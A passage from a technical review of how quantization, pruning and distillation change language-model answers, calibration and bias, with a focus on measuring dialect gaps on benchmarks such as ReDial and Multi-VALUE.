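A test set's flip rate then depends on how many near-ties it contains. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived an approximation for small shifts:

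flip rate ≈ ρ × (average size of the shift) / 2

Here ρ is the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of items per unit of margin. The formula divides by 2 because only shifts towards the other option can cause a flip, and about half of shifts go that way. Felicio tested this on compressed language models and found that 50.4% of shifts at fragile positions went towards a flip.

In Laya's figures, 4% of the full model's margins on familiar items were below 1, which means the best option was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. On the public benchmarks, the share was 59%. If those margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average shift were 0.5, the approximation would give flip rates of 1% and 15%. The measured rates under 4-bit rounding were higher, at 4.3% and 21.4%, partly because the real shifts were larger, with a standard deviation of 1.3 on the synthetic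 items, and so also flipped answers that were well outside the near-ties.

A tester can therefore list the answers most likely to change before compressing anything, using only the full model and no answer key. When Khan and Tiwari compared pairs of synthetic items, one that flipped under 4-bit rounding and one that did not, the flipped item had the smaller margin 91% of the time. The same check works on a test set that has each question in both standard and dialect form. If the full model has more near-ties on the dialect questions than on the standard ones, compression should change more of the dialect answers, even if it has no effect specific to dialect.

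Changing more choices need not mean making more errors, because some changes correct mistakes. The smallest reward model in the study by Shewale and colleagues was right on 87.5% of pairs before compression. One form of 4-bit rounding changed 30% of its wrong choices and only 10% of its right ones. The result was still a large net loss, with 258 right choices turned wrong and 110 wrong choices turned right, because the model had many more right choices to begin with. In a 1-billion-weight model, another 4-bit method made 60 choices worse and 59 better, so 4% of the choices changed but accuracy moved by only 0.03 points.

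### Flips that average bias scores hide

Changes in answers that cancel out in the average can still matter to the people they affect. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantized ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, each in five ways. They compared each model's answers to the same questions before and after quantization, using 13 social bias test sets with about 86,000 questions in all.

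Many answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average bias score had not changed significantly. On two multiple-choice sets, 13 to 14% of the answers switched, and on a set of open-ended conversations, 21% did. One of the multiple-choice sets, BBQ, describes an ambiguous situation and asks who did something, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

The 21% is the less certain figure because it depends on an automatic classifier to identify biased open-ended answers. A hand check on three other open-ended sets confirmed only 64% of the changes the classifier reported, so the true rate on the conversations may be lower. The multiple-choice figures don't depend on the classifier.

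Near-ties again accounted for many of the flips. On BBQ, 21% of the full model's least certain answers changed, compared with 6% of its most certain ones. On another set the figures were 11% and 1%. The researchers also trained a small model to be more or less certain on BBQ questions before rounding it to 4 bits, and the flip rate rose with its uncertainty. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that uncertainty causes flips, although the training may have altered other things.

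Averaging over models hid changes for particular groups. Across all the quantized models, BBQ answers about men shifted on average by 1.6 points towards biased answers. In one 4-bit version of the smallest model, the shift was 18.6 points, and 39% of the answers about men changed between biased and unbiased. In one compressed model, answers about short people shifted 14.1 points away from biased answers, but that result comes from only 64 questions. Larger models' average bias scores did not consistently change less often, whereas larger reward models were steadier in their individual choices. Eight-bit rounding caused far fewer changes than any 4-bit method.

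This makes Xu and colleagues' result less reassuring. They found that the average dialect bias of Llama-2 and Tülu-2 barely changed after compression. But the evidence from Hua, Lotfi and Chen is indirect, because their questions are about social groups and none of the 13 sets has the same question in two dialects.

### Probabilities that drift before answers do

Rounding and layer deletion damage Laya in different ways. Four-bit rounding in groups of 32 changed 5.5% of all the synthetic answers but left the calibration error near 5%. Deleting six layers changed few answers but raised the calibration error from 5.9% to 39.2%. The shortened model still ranked the options in nearly the same order, but it spread its probability much too evenly among them. With seven layers deleted, it gave its top option an average probability of 35%, down from 92%, although it was right as often as before.

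A standard repair is to divide the model's scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If "no" scores 0.5 more than "yes", its probability is 62%. Khan and Tiwari fitted a temperature of 0.24 for a model with six layers deleted. Dividing by 0.24 increases the lead to 2.08 and the probability to 89%. The repair doesn't change the order of the options, so every answer stays the same.

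Fitting the temperature on labelled items reduced the calibration error to 2.8%. A second method uses no labels and chooses the temperature that brings the shortened model's probabilities closest to the full model's on the same texts. Its calibration error was 3.6%, still lower than the full model's. Each temperature was fitted on some of the synthetic sets and tested on another.

The repair worked less well on unfamiliar questions. On the personnel questions, which had new option names, the calibration error after the labelled repair was 14.8%, about twice the full model's 7.5%. The method without labels gave 7.1%. On the public benchmarks the full model was overconfident, with an average stated probability of 57% but an accuracy of 37%. The shortened model's flat scores happened to offset this, so its calibration error was 7.5% before the repair and 9.0% after. A temperature fitted on standard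 English may likewise be wrong for dialect or misspelled text, so a tester should check it on each form separately.

Deleting twelve layers changed 44% of the answers on familiar items, and adjusting the temperature can't restore them. Khan and Tiwari then distilled the full model into the remaining 16 layers, training them for two passes over the original 2,818 cases to reproduce the full model's probabilities.

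| | Full model | 12 layers deleted | 12 deleted, then distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar items | 88.0% | 54.6% | 87.4% |
| Flip rate, familiar items | – | 44.0% | 8.6% |
| Flip rate, new option names | – | 25.3% | 11.4% |
| Flip rate, public benchmarks | – | 62.5% | 45.0% |

The distilled model nearly matches the full model's accuracy on familiar items, but the two disagree on almost half of the benchmark questions. The training text contained nothing like those questions, and nobody has tested whether a broader selection of text would have helped. Distillation also did harm where deleting layers had caused little damage. With eight layers deleted, it raised the flip rate on familiar items from 2.5% to 5.8%.

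Some of these figures are specific to Laya. On a similar model with a different 22-layer core, 4-bit rounding changed the answers to 13.2% of all items, close to the 11.0% on Laya. But deleting six layers changed 21.4% on that model and only 3.7% on Laya, so a developer would have to measure again how many layers can be deleted from a given model. Language models wrote and labelled the synthetic items, which may be tidier than real messages. The results give a reason to expect uneven damage on text with dialect or typing errors, but the study did not measure it because it has no parallel items of either kind.

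### Shortcuts in smaller BERT models

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar data appeared in compressed language models well before Laya. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a twelve-layer Google model that developers commonly trained further for single tasks. For one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they trained BERT and its compressed versions on a standard collection of sentence pairs. They then tested the models on familiar pairs and on HANS, a set that catches models relying on shared words. "The nurse thanked the patient" and "The patient thanked the nurse" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other.

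| Model | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| DistilBERT (distilled) | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| MiniLM (distilled) | 83.1% | 51.4% |
| 40% of weights pruned | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% of weights pruned | 83.4% | 52.8% |

The compressed models lost at most 2 points on familiar pairs and 5 to 9 on HANS, where guessing gives about 50%. On a fact-checking task, pruning 60% of the weights did not reduce accuracy on familiar examples but lowered it by 1 to 2 points on two sets designed to remove misleading clues. On a third task, recognising questions with the same meaning, DistilBERT lost 1 point on familiar questions and less than 1 on unfamiliar ones, though even full BERT did very badly on the unfamiliar ones.

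Du and colleagues attribute the losses to shortcuts, superficial clues that often give the right answer in the training data. Questions are easy if these clues give away the answer and hard otherwise. As they removed more of BERT's weights, accuracy fell faster on the hard questions. The accuracy gap between easy and hard questions grew from 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed to 22.7 points with 85% removed.

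They then tried to weaken the shortcuts by training MiniLM with less confident targets on the easy examples. Accuracy on HANS rose from 51.4% to 57.8%, with no loss on familiar pairs, which supports the explanation. But the models' small size may be as much the cause as compression. Two six-layer models made without distillation, one by cutting BERT in half and one by training from scratch, had almost as large a relative loss on unfamiliar data as the distilled models.

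This work did not test quantization, and its models are tiny by current standards. Its relevance to dialect is also uncertain. A model that relies on the exact wording of standard English could lose that clue when a speaker leaves out "is", but HANS tests whether similar wording in two sentences misleads a model, which is a different problem.

### Corruption and changes of style

Evidence from image models suggests that the effect of compression on unfamiliar inputs depends on how they are unfamiliar. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, later part of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested more than 8,000 quantized versions of ten CLIP-type models, which match pictures with written descriptions. Among versions that lost less than 2% on ordinary pictures, quantization made models more robust to corruption such as noise,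 blur and bad weather, with an average relative gain of 8.9%. It made them slightly less robust to changes of style, such as sketches in place of photographs, and to unusually difficult natural pictures.

In one of their examples, severe blur lowered a model's accuracy by 35.6 points at 16 bits and 30.7 points at 8 bits. A much smaller test in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had the opposite result. On 100 pictures, blur lowered a 4-bit model's accuracy by 3 points and did not change the accuracy of its 16-bit version. But the test used only pictures that the 4-bit model had already answered correctly, so that model started at 100% and could only fall. Both versions scored 97% on the blurred pictures.

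Bouguerra and colleagues propose that rounding filters out fine detail. A model represents a picture with strong, broad features and many weak, fine ones. Rounding errors are about as large as the weak features and obscure them, so the quantized model depends more on the strong ones. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, which now matters less, but recognising an object in an unfamiliar style needs that detail. The broad features can also include misleading ones, such as the background. On animals in unusual surroundings, simple 4-bit rounding widened the relative accuracy gap by 12.5 points, so the concern about shortcuts applies to quantization too. A more careful method limited the widening to 4 points at 4 bits and caused no significant widening at 8 bits.

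If the same holds for text, with typing errors acting like corruption and dialect like a change of style, compression would narrow the noise gap and widen the dialect gap in the same model. The analogy has weak points. Noise in a picture is spread thinly over thousands of pixels, whereas a typing error can replace one token with several unrelated ones. A text model may be unable to ignore such an error as fine detail. Many of the quantized image models were also trained further after quantization, which helped them adapt, but developers often quantize text models without further training. Quantizing the part of the model that reads text also made calibration much worse unless training followed.

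The near-tie account leads to a different prediction for typing errors. If misspellings make the full model less certain, compression should change more answers on misspelled text than on clean text. Both predictions could still be right, because many answers can flip in both directions and leave the noise gap unchanged or even smaller. A test to tell them apart needs flip rates as well as scores for clean, misspelled and dialect versions of the same questions.

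## Testing a model on English dialects

Most benchmarks exist only in standard English, so a tester measuring a dialect gap has to find or make a dialect version of each item. Software can convert the standard items using grammatical rules, speakers of the dialect can rewrite them, or a language model can rewrite them while people check the result. The tester can also collect text that speakers wrote for their own purposes.

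The choice of method affects the score, partly because the methods produce different amounts of dialect. Few speakers use every feature of their dialect all the time. Someone may leave out "is" in one message and keep it in the next. The density of a feature is how often it appears where it could.

| Source of the dialect text | Density of features | Spelling and slang | Speakers' judgement | Standard version of each item |
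|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical rules | Set in the software | Mostly missing | On samples only | Yes |
| Rewriting by speakers | Up to the rewriter | Included | Often one or two people per item | Yes |
| Rewriting by a language model | Often kept low by filters | Whatever the model knows | Depends on who checks | Yes |
| Text that speakers wrote | Natural | Included | Built in | Usually not |

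### Rewriting by grammatical rules

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, describe software that turns standard English into any of 50 dialects. Its 189 rules come from an atlas in which 87 linguists recorded the grammar of 75 varieties of English. The software first labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words, then applies a rule wherever the sentence meets its conditions. Three of the rules, applied one after another, change a sentence like this:

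| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard sentence | There's a nurse who speaks Polish, but the doctor is busy. |
| "It" replaces "there" | It's a nurse who speaks Polish, but the doctor is busy. |
| The verb loses its -s | It's a nurse who speak Polish, but the doctor is busy. |
| "Is" drops out | It's a nurse who speak Polish, but the doctor busy. |

The first rule makes a small change that can mislead a model. Under this rule, "It's a nurse who speaks Polish" means that such a nurse is available. In standard English the sentence identifies someone, so a model that knows only that reading may misinterpret it. Other rules move whole phrases. One for Colloquial Singapore English turns "Anna was examined by the doctor" into "Anna give the doctor examine".

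The software uses the atlas's ratings to set how often it applies each dialect feature. It always applies features that the atlas lists as obligatory in the dialect, applies rare ones 30% of the time, and applies those in between 60% of the time. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, this changed 85% of the questions for Indian English but only 22% for Chicano English. A tester can raise or lower these probabilities, which isn't possible with a fixed test set.

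Ziems and colleagues asked 72 speakers of ten dialects to mark mistakes in the rewritten sentences. Of the 92 rules with enough judgements, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, and none fell below 81%. But several rules often apply to the same question, and if eight rules are each right 95% of the time, only 66% of the questions come out without a mistake. Speakers of Indian English accepted 66% of the rewritten CoQA questions as they stood, and speakers of Chicano English accepted 83%. The 72 speakers included 29 speakers of Chicano English but only one of Urban African American English.

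The rules don't change vocabulary, and they follow linguists' transcriptions, which may not match how people spell when they type. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the resulting text too hard or too easy. Ziems and colleagues found it slightly too hard. BERT scored 77.2% on the standard questions, 70.8% on the raw Indian English versions and 72.3% after speakers had corrected them, so the uncorrected text overstated the drop in score by about a third. But the speakers were correcting the software's output, so they had little reason to add their own slang or spellings.

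In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) compared rule-generated dialect text with versions that speakers of African American English had written from the standard text. Scores fell further as the rules were applied more densely, but even at the highest density they fell less than they did on the speakers' versions. A tester therefore can't treat a gap measured with rule-generated text as either an upper or a lower limit on the real one.

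The rules make very large tests possible. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) applied them to nine collections of news, health claims and social media posts, producing about 195,000 texts in 50 dialects. It then tested 16 detectors, programs that label a text as disinformation or not. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were disinformation with the share of disinformation that the detector flagged.

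Ten of the detectors had been trained for the task, in this experiment on standard English only. On dialect versions of texts written by people, nine of them lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points. The tenth gained 11 points. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between its earlier training on tweets about Covid-19 and the test's news articles. Scores on texts written by AI stayed level or rose. The other six detectors, general-purpose language models with no training for the task, did much worse. The best of them, Mistral-7B, scored 78.3% on dialect text, 11 points below its score on standard text. The paper also reports that Mistral-7B missed 99.3% of the dialect disinformation, which is hard to reconcile with that score. A detector that misses nearly all of it can't score much above 50% on this version of F1, so the two numbers presumably come from different counts.

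The rewriting mostly caused false alarms, in which a detector flagged a legitimate text, but the averages don't show this. Lucas and colleagues collected 31,189 errors that appeared only in the dialect versions, and 27,020 of them were false alarms. In 81% of the false alarms, the detector gave its answer a probability above 95%, so passing uncertain cases to a person would not have caught those.

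Some errors may reflect the rewriting rules more than dialect. One of the paper's sample rewrites changes "Our democracy is" to "Our democracys are", and a detector that fails on it may be reacting to the misspelling. Lucas and colleagues expect larger losses on real dialect text, but they couldn't check because nobody has collected disinformation originally written in a non-standard dialect.

### Rewriting by speakers

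ReDial, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, has 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning, each in both standard English and African American English. Thirteen people who identify as speakers of African American English rewrote the problems, and those who worked on the programming problems had a background in computer science. The researchers told them to make each problem sound natural without changing numbers, names or code. A second speaker then checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that no essential information was missing. The researchers also inspected further items that GPT-4o had flagged as doubtful.

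Human rewriting captures spelling, slang and turns of phrase that the rules miss, but each item reflects one person's idea of the dialect. The eleven rewriters who gave personal details were between 23 and 35 years old, all had degrees, and nine were men. The published samples contain several dialect features in almost every sentence, with spellings such as "gon'" and "tryna". People may well use more dialect when asked to write in it than when asking for help with a calculation, but the study did not measure this.

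The rewriters also changed the instructions around each problem, which should stay identical in a careful comparison. The standard instruction is to encode the answer between two markers, but in a dialect version it is to "wrap" the answer up. In one programming problem, GPT-4o mistook the instruction to give a function a certain name for a general remark. Such an error counts towards the dialect gap even if the model could solve the problem.

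In the 2024 tests, almost every model did significantly worse on the dialect version. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. About four fifths of that drop came from planning problems, where it solved 188 of 240 in standard English and only 75 in dialect. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, the overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. Testers should therefore report the gap for each type of question and use the prompt that their own system will use.

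Yang rebuilt ReDial in 2026 as 1,200 multiple-choice pairs and ran newer models on it. The rebuilding removed duplicates and repaired faulty items. In one, a search-and-replace had turned the name of a number sequence into the name of a function, so the question made no sense in either form. With step-by-step reasoning, the accuracies, averaged over the four kinds of question, were:

| Model | Standard | African American English | Gap |
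|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen-3, larger version | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion weights | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 points |
| Llama-3, 70 billion weights | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 points |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion weights | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 points |
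| Gemma-3, 12 billion weights | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 points |

Every model also had a gap when told to answer without reasoning, from 2.1 to 5.2 points. GPT-5.5's error rate rose 3.1 points, from 8.9% to 12.0%, so a person writing in the dialect got about a third more wrong answers. Because the test has changed, it is impossible to tell whether the gaps have narrowed since 2024.

The planning problems help explain the smallest gaps in the table. The 8-billion-weight Qwen did almost 6 points better in dialect on these problems, while its gap on the other three kinds of question was 3.9 points. The smaller Gemma solved only 2 to 3% of the planning problems in either form, partly because Yang required answers in seconds, and such low scores leave little room for a gap.

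People can also rewrite dialect text in standard English. ParallelAAVE (2020) pairs real tweets in African American English with standard English versions that people wrote. The density of dialect features, the spelling and the slang are therefore authentic, at least for social media. Because tweets don't have right answers, the set can be used to test how a model represents or predicts dialect text, but not how accurately it answers questions. A clinic could use the same method by asking dialect speakers to rewrite real patients' questions in standard English and then adding the answers.

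### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can rewrite a benchmark quickly, without being limited to a list of rules. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make many kinds of small change to test items, including rewriting them in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The researchers discarded rewrites that changed more characters than expected. For the four classification tasks, four people then judged whether each remaining rewrite was fluent and had the intended change, and chose the right answer without seeing the original item's answer. For the mathematics and instruction-following tasks, the researchers did a shorter check themselves.

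The limit on changed characters is most likely to exclude the rewrites with the most Singlish. A fluent rewrite may also be inauthentic, and only people who speak Singlish can judge whether anyone would write it. The published example turns "He would not say no" into "He dun wan say no". "Dun wan" means "doesn't want to", which is slightly different from the original and could change the answer to a question about what the man did.

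GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage on Singlish it wrote itself. Otmakhova and colleagues found no link between how often people accepted a given kind of GPT-4o rewrite and how well GPT-4o performed on it. This only partly eases the concern, because GPT-4o won't write Singlish expressions it hasn't learned, so the test can't show whether any model fails to understand them.

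*FLUKE* measures the share of items on which a model went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the text was changed. Rewriting math problems in Singlish changed the outcome on 1% of items for GPT-5 and 6% for Llama 3.1. The figure was between 11% and 15% for all five models on instructions a program can check, such as using exactly two bullet points. It was 2.9% for GPT-5 and 24.5% for GPT-4o on a task that asks whom a pronoun refers to.

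Because the score counts gains as well as losses, it doesn't measure the dialect gap. Each test also has only about 100 items. In the invented test described earlier, 1,000 pairs gave a margin of about 2 points either way on the extra loss. With 100 pairs the margin would be about 7 points, more than most of the gaps in Yang's table. *FLUKE* is useful for finding which tasks are sensitive to dialect, but a tester would need a larger set to measure how compression affects any of them.

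### Text and slang from dialect speakers

Text that people wrote or said without a tester in mind contains dialect features at their natural rate. BESSTIE, a set of British, Indian and Australian English texts, tests whether a model recognises sentiment and sarcasm. According to *DiaLLM* (2026), it was the only English dialect benchmark that specifically covered all three varieties. Such a set has no standard English version of each text, so if a model does worse on the Indian texts than on the British ones, their topics or humour may be harder.

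M-MD3 is an attempt to avoid this problem. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes it as a dataset that combines natural conversations in US and Indian English with versions converted into a dialect or a standardised form. Models did worse on Indian English, both at predicting a missing word and at choosing it from a list.

Unpaired text is still useful for testing compression. The full and compressed models answer the same Indian English items, so the loss from compression on those items is a fair measurement, and the tester can compare it with the loss on the standard English items. The comparison is weaker if one set has more near-ties, where the full model barely prefers one answer over another. The tester can check for this using the full model's margins.

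Slang needs a separate test because grammatical rules don't cover it. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) started with lists of 940 Indian and 2,540 Australian expressions. One native speaker per country removed irrelevant or wrong entries, leaving 64 and 313. A tester who takes slang from the web without this step would mostly be testing entries that don't belong.

The researchers took example sentences for the remaining expressions from Urban Dictionary, a website anyone can contribute to, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four longer scenes for each. They blanked out the expression and asked seven models, all with under 10 billion weights, to fill the gap. The models produced the exact expression 2% of the time, and 4% when told that the answer was Australian or Indian slang. When given four options, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They scored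 54% on Indian English and 44% on Australian English. The best model on the longer scenes, a Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, chose correctly for 80% of the Indian blanks and 59% of the Australian ones.

The 2% figure is a poor measure of understanding, because a model can understand a sentence and still fill the blank with a different word. One model put "pie" where the answer was "maggot bag", Australian slang for a meat pie, so it had understood the sentence. The same model showed no such understanding when it put "34" where the answer was "amber fluid", which means beer. The multiple-choice version is fairer, but its wrong options were random slang from the same country, and a model can often rule them out by grammar alone. Neither version requires the model to understand a message that contains the slang and act on it, as a clinic's assistant would.

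The test also has no matching items in standard English, so it can't measure a dialect gap. Dilsiz and colleagues ran the four text-generating models only in 8-bit versions, so their results don't show whether compression contributed to the errors.

A test of a compressed model should start with questions that have known answers, paired with versions rewritten by more than one speaker of the dialect that the users write. Converting the same questions into dialect with automatic rules takes little extra work. Testing with few and then many dialect features shows how much the result depends on how heavily a person uses dialect, and turning off one rule at a time can show which feature causes the errors. After reading through BERT's errors, Ziems and colleagues suspected that two rules, one that drops prepositions and one that uses "one" to introduce relative clauses, caused much of its large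 drop in performance on Singapore English.

### Where the dialect gap comes from

*The Dialect Tax*, which includes Yang's rerun of ReDial, looks for the cause of the gap at each stage between the written text and the model's answer. The tokenizer is a plausible cause.

The first step was to check that the two halves of each pair mean the same thing. Yang compared their embeddings on rule-made text in five dialects, and the average similarity was above 0.98 in all five. Standard sentences compared with versions that had random letter changes, unusual capitals or a translation into another language scored between 0.66 and 0.98. The real tweets in ParallelAAVE scored 0.92, lower than the rule-made text, which fits the other evidence that the rules leave out much of what people actually write. These scores make it unlikely that bad rewriting explains the whole gap, but embeddings capture meaning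 only roughly. Two sentences with different meanings, such as "Anna is at the clinic" and "Anna be at the clinic", could easily get a high score.

The second step was to count tokens, which gave the mixed results described earlier. On rule-made text, the dialects ranked in the same order by token count for all seven tokenizers, from those of BERT and GPT-2 to GPT-5's. Appalachian English took the most tokens and Singapore English the fewest. But Singapore English lowered scores the most in the tests by Ziems and colleagues, taking BERT from 77.2% to 61.5% on CoQA, which suggests that extra tokens are not the main cause of errors.

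The character-by-character test described earlier used the ReDial problems and nine models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Yang left the models' weights and vocabularies unchanged. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, a split that chance could easily produce. The models also remained less certain about what would come next in the dialect text, which had the higher average uncertainty in 93% of the pairs, both with normal tokens and with single characters.

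Yang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess from a model's hidden state whether the question had been in dialect. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the model holds at the point where it gives its answer. The probe could tell the two forms apart in both conditions.

| Model | Probe accuracy, normal tokens | Probe accuracy, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 99.0% | 94.5% |
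| Llama, 8 billion | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 99.8% | 86.4% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 100.0% | 97.5% |

A probe that guessed would score 50%. Information about dialect is evidently still there when the tokenizer's usual pieces are gone, but the probe can't show that the model uses it or that it causes errors. ReDial's speakers used fillers and distinctive spellings throughout, so the two forms are easy to separate.

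When a model trains on a text, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of one number per weight that gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Yang next calculated a gradient for each ReDial problem in nine models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, condensed each gradient to 8,192 numbers, and compared pairs of gradients by cosine similarity. If a model learned the same thing from both forms of a problem, the two gradients would be nearly alike.

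| Pair of texts | Average similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated problems in standard English | 0.57 |
| A problem and a copy with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| A problem and a copy with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| A problem and a copy with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| A problem and its African American English version | 0.35 |

The gradients for the same problem in dialect and in standard English were less similar than the gradients for two unrelated problems in standard English. Yang concludes that models find dialect harder to learn from. The table also shows that replacing one character in twenty is enough to lower the similarity below that of the unrelated pairs, so the measure responds more to the surface of a text than to its content. The unrelated problems share the style of the benchmarks they come from, which may be why their gradients are so similar.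 Overall, the similarity of a pair's gradients was not related to whether the models solved the problem.

In the same experiment, all nine models predicted dialect text worse than standard text, by about 0.8 bits per token. On average, they gave a dialect token a probability roughly 1.75 times lower than a standard token. Splitting a word into more tokens tends to make the average token easier to predict, so the difference per word is probably larger.

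After this first stage, developers usually train a model further using a reward model. Yang gave ten reward models each ReDial problem in standard English and in dialect, with the same correct answer both times. Eight showed a statistically significant difference in scores between the two forms, but in no consistent direction. Overall, the reward models gave higher scores when programming problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in dialect, though all the differences were small. Two related reward models, one built from a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, differed in which form they scored higher.

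Yang also had the reward models score single words as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Words and fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than those found only in the standard texts, such as "regardless". This is hard to interpret because neither is a sensible answer. The result on whole problems is closer to real use, but it is also limited because training generally uses a reward model to compare different answers to the same question. If every answer to a dialect question gets a lower score, the highest-scoring answer need not change. It would be more informative to test whether reward models more often give the worse of two answers the higher score when the question is in dialect.

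Finally, Yang compared dialect with deliberately damaged and translated versions of the standard text. African American English made the models slightly less certain about the next token than random character errors did on average, but it reduced their accuracy far more. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points on the dialect version and by 0.04 to 1.2 points on the others. Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern in larger models in 2024, when they added errors to standard problems until the text was as hard to predict as the dialect version. A test with typing errors therefore can't replace a test with dialect, even if the two have the same perplexity.

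The experiments rule out the explanation that the gap exists only because the tokenizer cuts up dialect words when the model reads them. The tokenizer could still contribute, because the nine models had learned from text cut up in the usual way, and any harm from uneven cutting during training would remain in their weights when they read single characters. Nine models are also too few to detect a modest effect. Yang trained no models, so the experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from a shortage of dialect in the training text. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers, as Altıntaş and colleagues did, and with different amounts of dialect text, then testing them all on paired questions.

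## What compression does to dialect gaps

Uncompressed models already do worse on African American English than on standard English. Only one published study, from 2024, appears to have directly measured whether compression widens that gap on text. It tested how well models predict dialect text, not how well they answer questions written in it. The strongest later evidence comes from speech recognition.

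### Perplexity on tweets and books

Xu and colleagues took Llama-2 and Tülu-2, each in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights, and compressed each of the four models in 35 ways. Four pruning methods removed 10% to 60% of the weights, and three quantization methods stored the weights in 8 or 4 bits. Every version then predicted two sets of tweets, one classified as African American English and one as White-aligned English, which stood in for the standard form. These are some of the perplexities for the larger Llama-2, where lower is better:

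| Version | African American English | Standard English | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 27.37 | 18.99 | 8.38 | 1.44 |
| 8 bits | 27.46 | 19.04 | 8.42 | 1.44 |
| 4 bits (AWQ) | 27.80 | 19.23 | 8.57 | 1.45 |
| 4 bits (GPTQ) | 28.01 | 19.33 | 8.68 | 1.45 |
| Half the weights removed (Wanda) | 32.75 | 23.11 | 9.64 | 1.42 |
| Half removed (smallest weights) | 37.45 | 25.42 | 12.03 | 1.47 |
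| 60% removed (Wanda) | 62.49 | 47.87 | 14.62 | 1.31 |

A ratio of 1.44 means the model gave a typical token in the standard tweets 1.44 times the probability it gave one in the African American English tweets. Quantization left both perplexities almost unchanged. Removing half the weights raised both by 18 to 37%, depending on the method, but the ratio stayed between 1.40 and 1.47. From this, Xu and colleagues conclude that compression maintains the dialect bias. One set of their figures is unusable because the GPTQ results for the smaller Tülu-2 repeat those for the smaller Llama-2 digit for digit.

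They also pointed out that a model with half its weights removed still predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English (23.11 against 27.37 in the table, where lower is better). They argued that a speaker of White-aligned English can therefore pay half as much as a speaker of African American English and get better service.

Pruning can make a model worse at standard English tweets than the full model is at African American English tweets, depending on how the weights are removed. In the larger Llama-2, this didn't happen with any of the four pruning methods when they could remove weights anywhere. But some hardware runs a pruned model faster only if the remaining weights follow a regular pattern, such as two kept out of every four. Seven of the eight versions with such a pattern had perplexities of 27.60 to 46.16 on standard English tweets, worse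 than the full model's 27.37 on African American English tweets.

Removing half the weights is also more than most developers would accept. *UniComp* reports that doing so lowered the score of the newer Llama-3.1, with 8 billion weights, from 61.4% to 40.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in standard English.

### What perplexity leaves out

The two sets of tweets don't contain the same messages, so the difference between them may come from topic or slang as well as dialect. In these results, the kind of text had a larger effect than dialect. The full 13-billion-weight Llama-2 had a perplexity of 8.55 on literature in African American English, compared with 18.99 on tweets in standard English. Lower perplexity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves a group of speakers better.

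Comparing the same text before and after compression avoids this problem, so the small changes under quantization are good evidence that Llama-2's average predictions barely changed. Accuracy can still fall. When Xu and colleagues trained their own copy of the smaller Tülu-2 and quantized it to 4 bits, its MMLU score fell from 48.8% to 43.9% with AWQ and to 41.5% with GPTQ. In the original Tülu-2 of that size, AWQ raised perplexity on standard tweets by only 2.5%. Xu and colleagues didn't test questions in dialect, so the loss for dialect speakers could have been larger, smaller or the same.

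Perplexity carries some information about accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports results on test questions rewritten in several dialects. Singaporean English raised perplexity the most and also lowered accuracy the most.

Perplexity is a poorer guide for individual messages. When Yang made models read one character at a time, their uncertainty while reading a question changed, and so did their uncertainty about the answer, but the two changes were unrelated across 13,197 pairs of questions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether a post gets the same sentiment label in African American English and standard English, which an average over tokens would miss. Among posts whose label was the same in two African American English versions, 13% to 48%, depending on the model, got a different label in standard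 English. Nobody had compressed the models for either test.

### Accuracy tests since 2024

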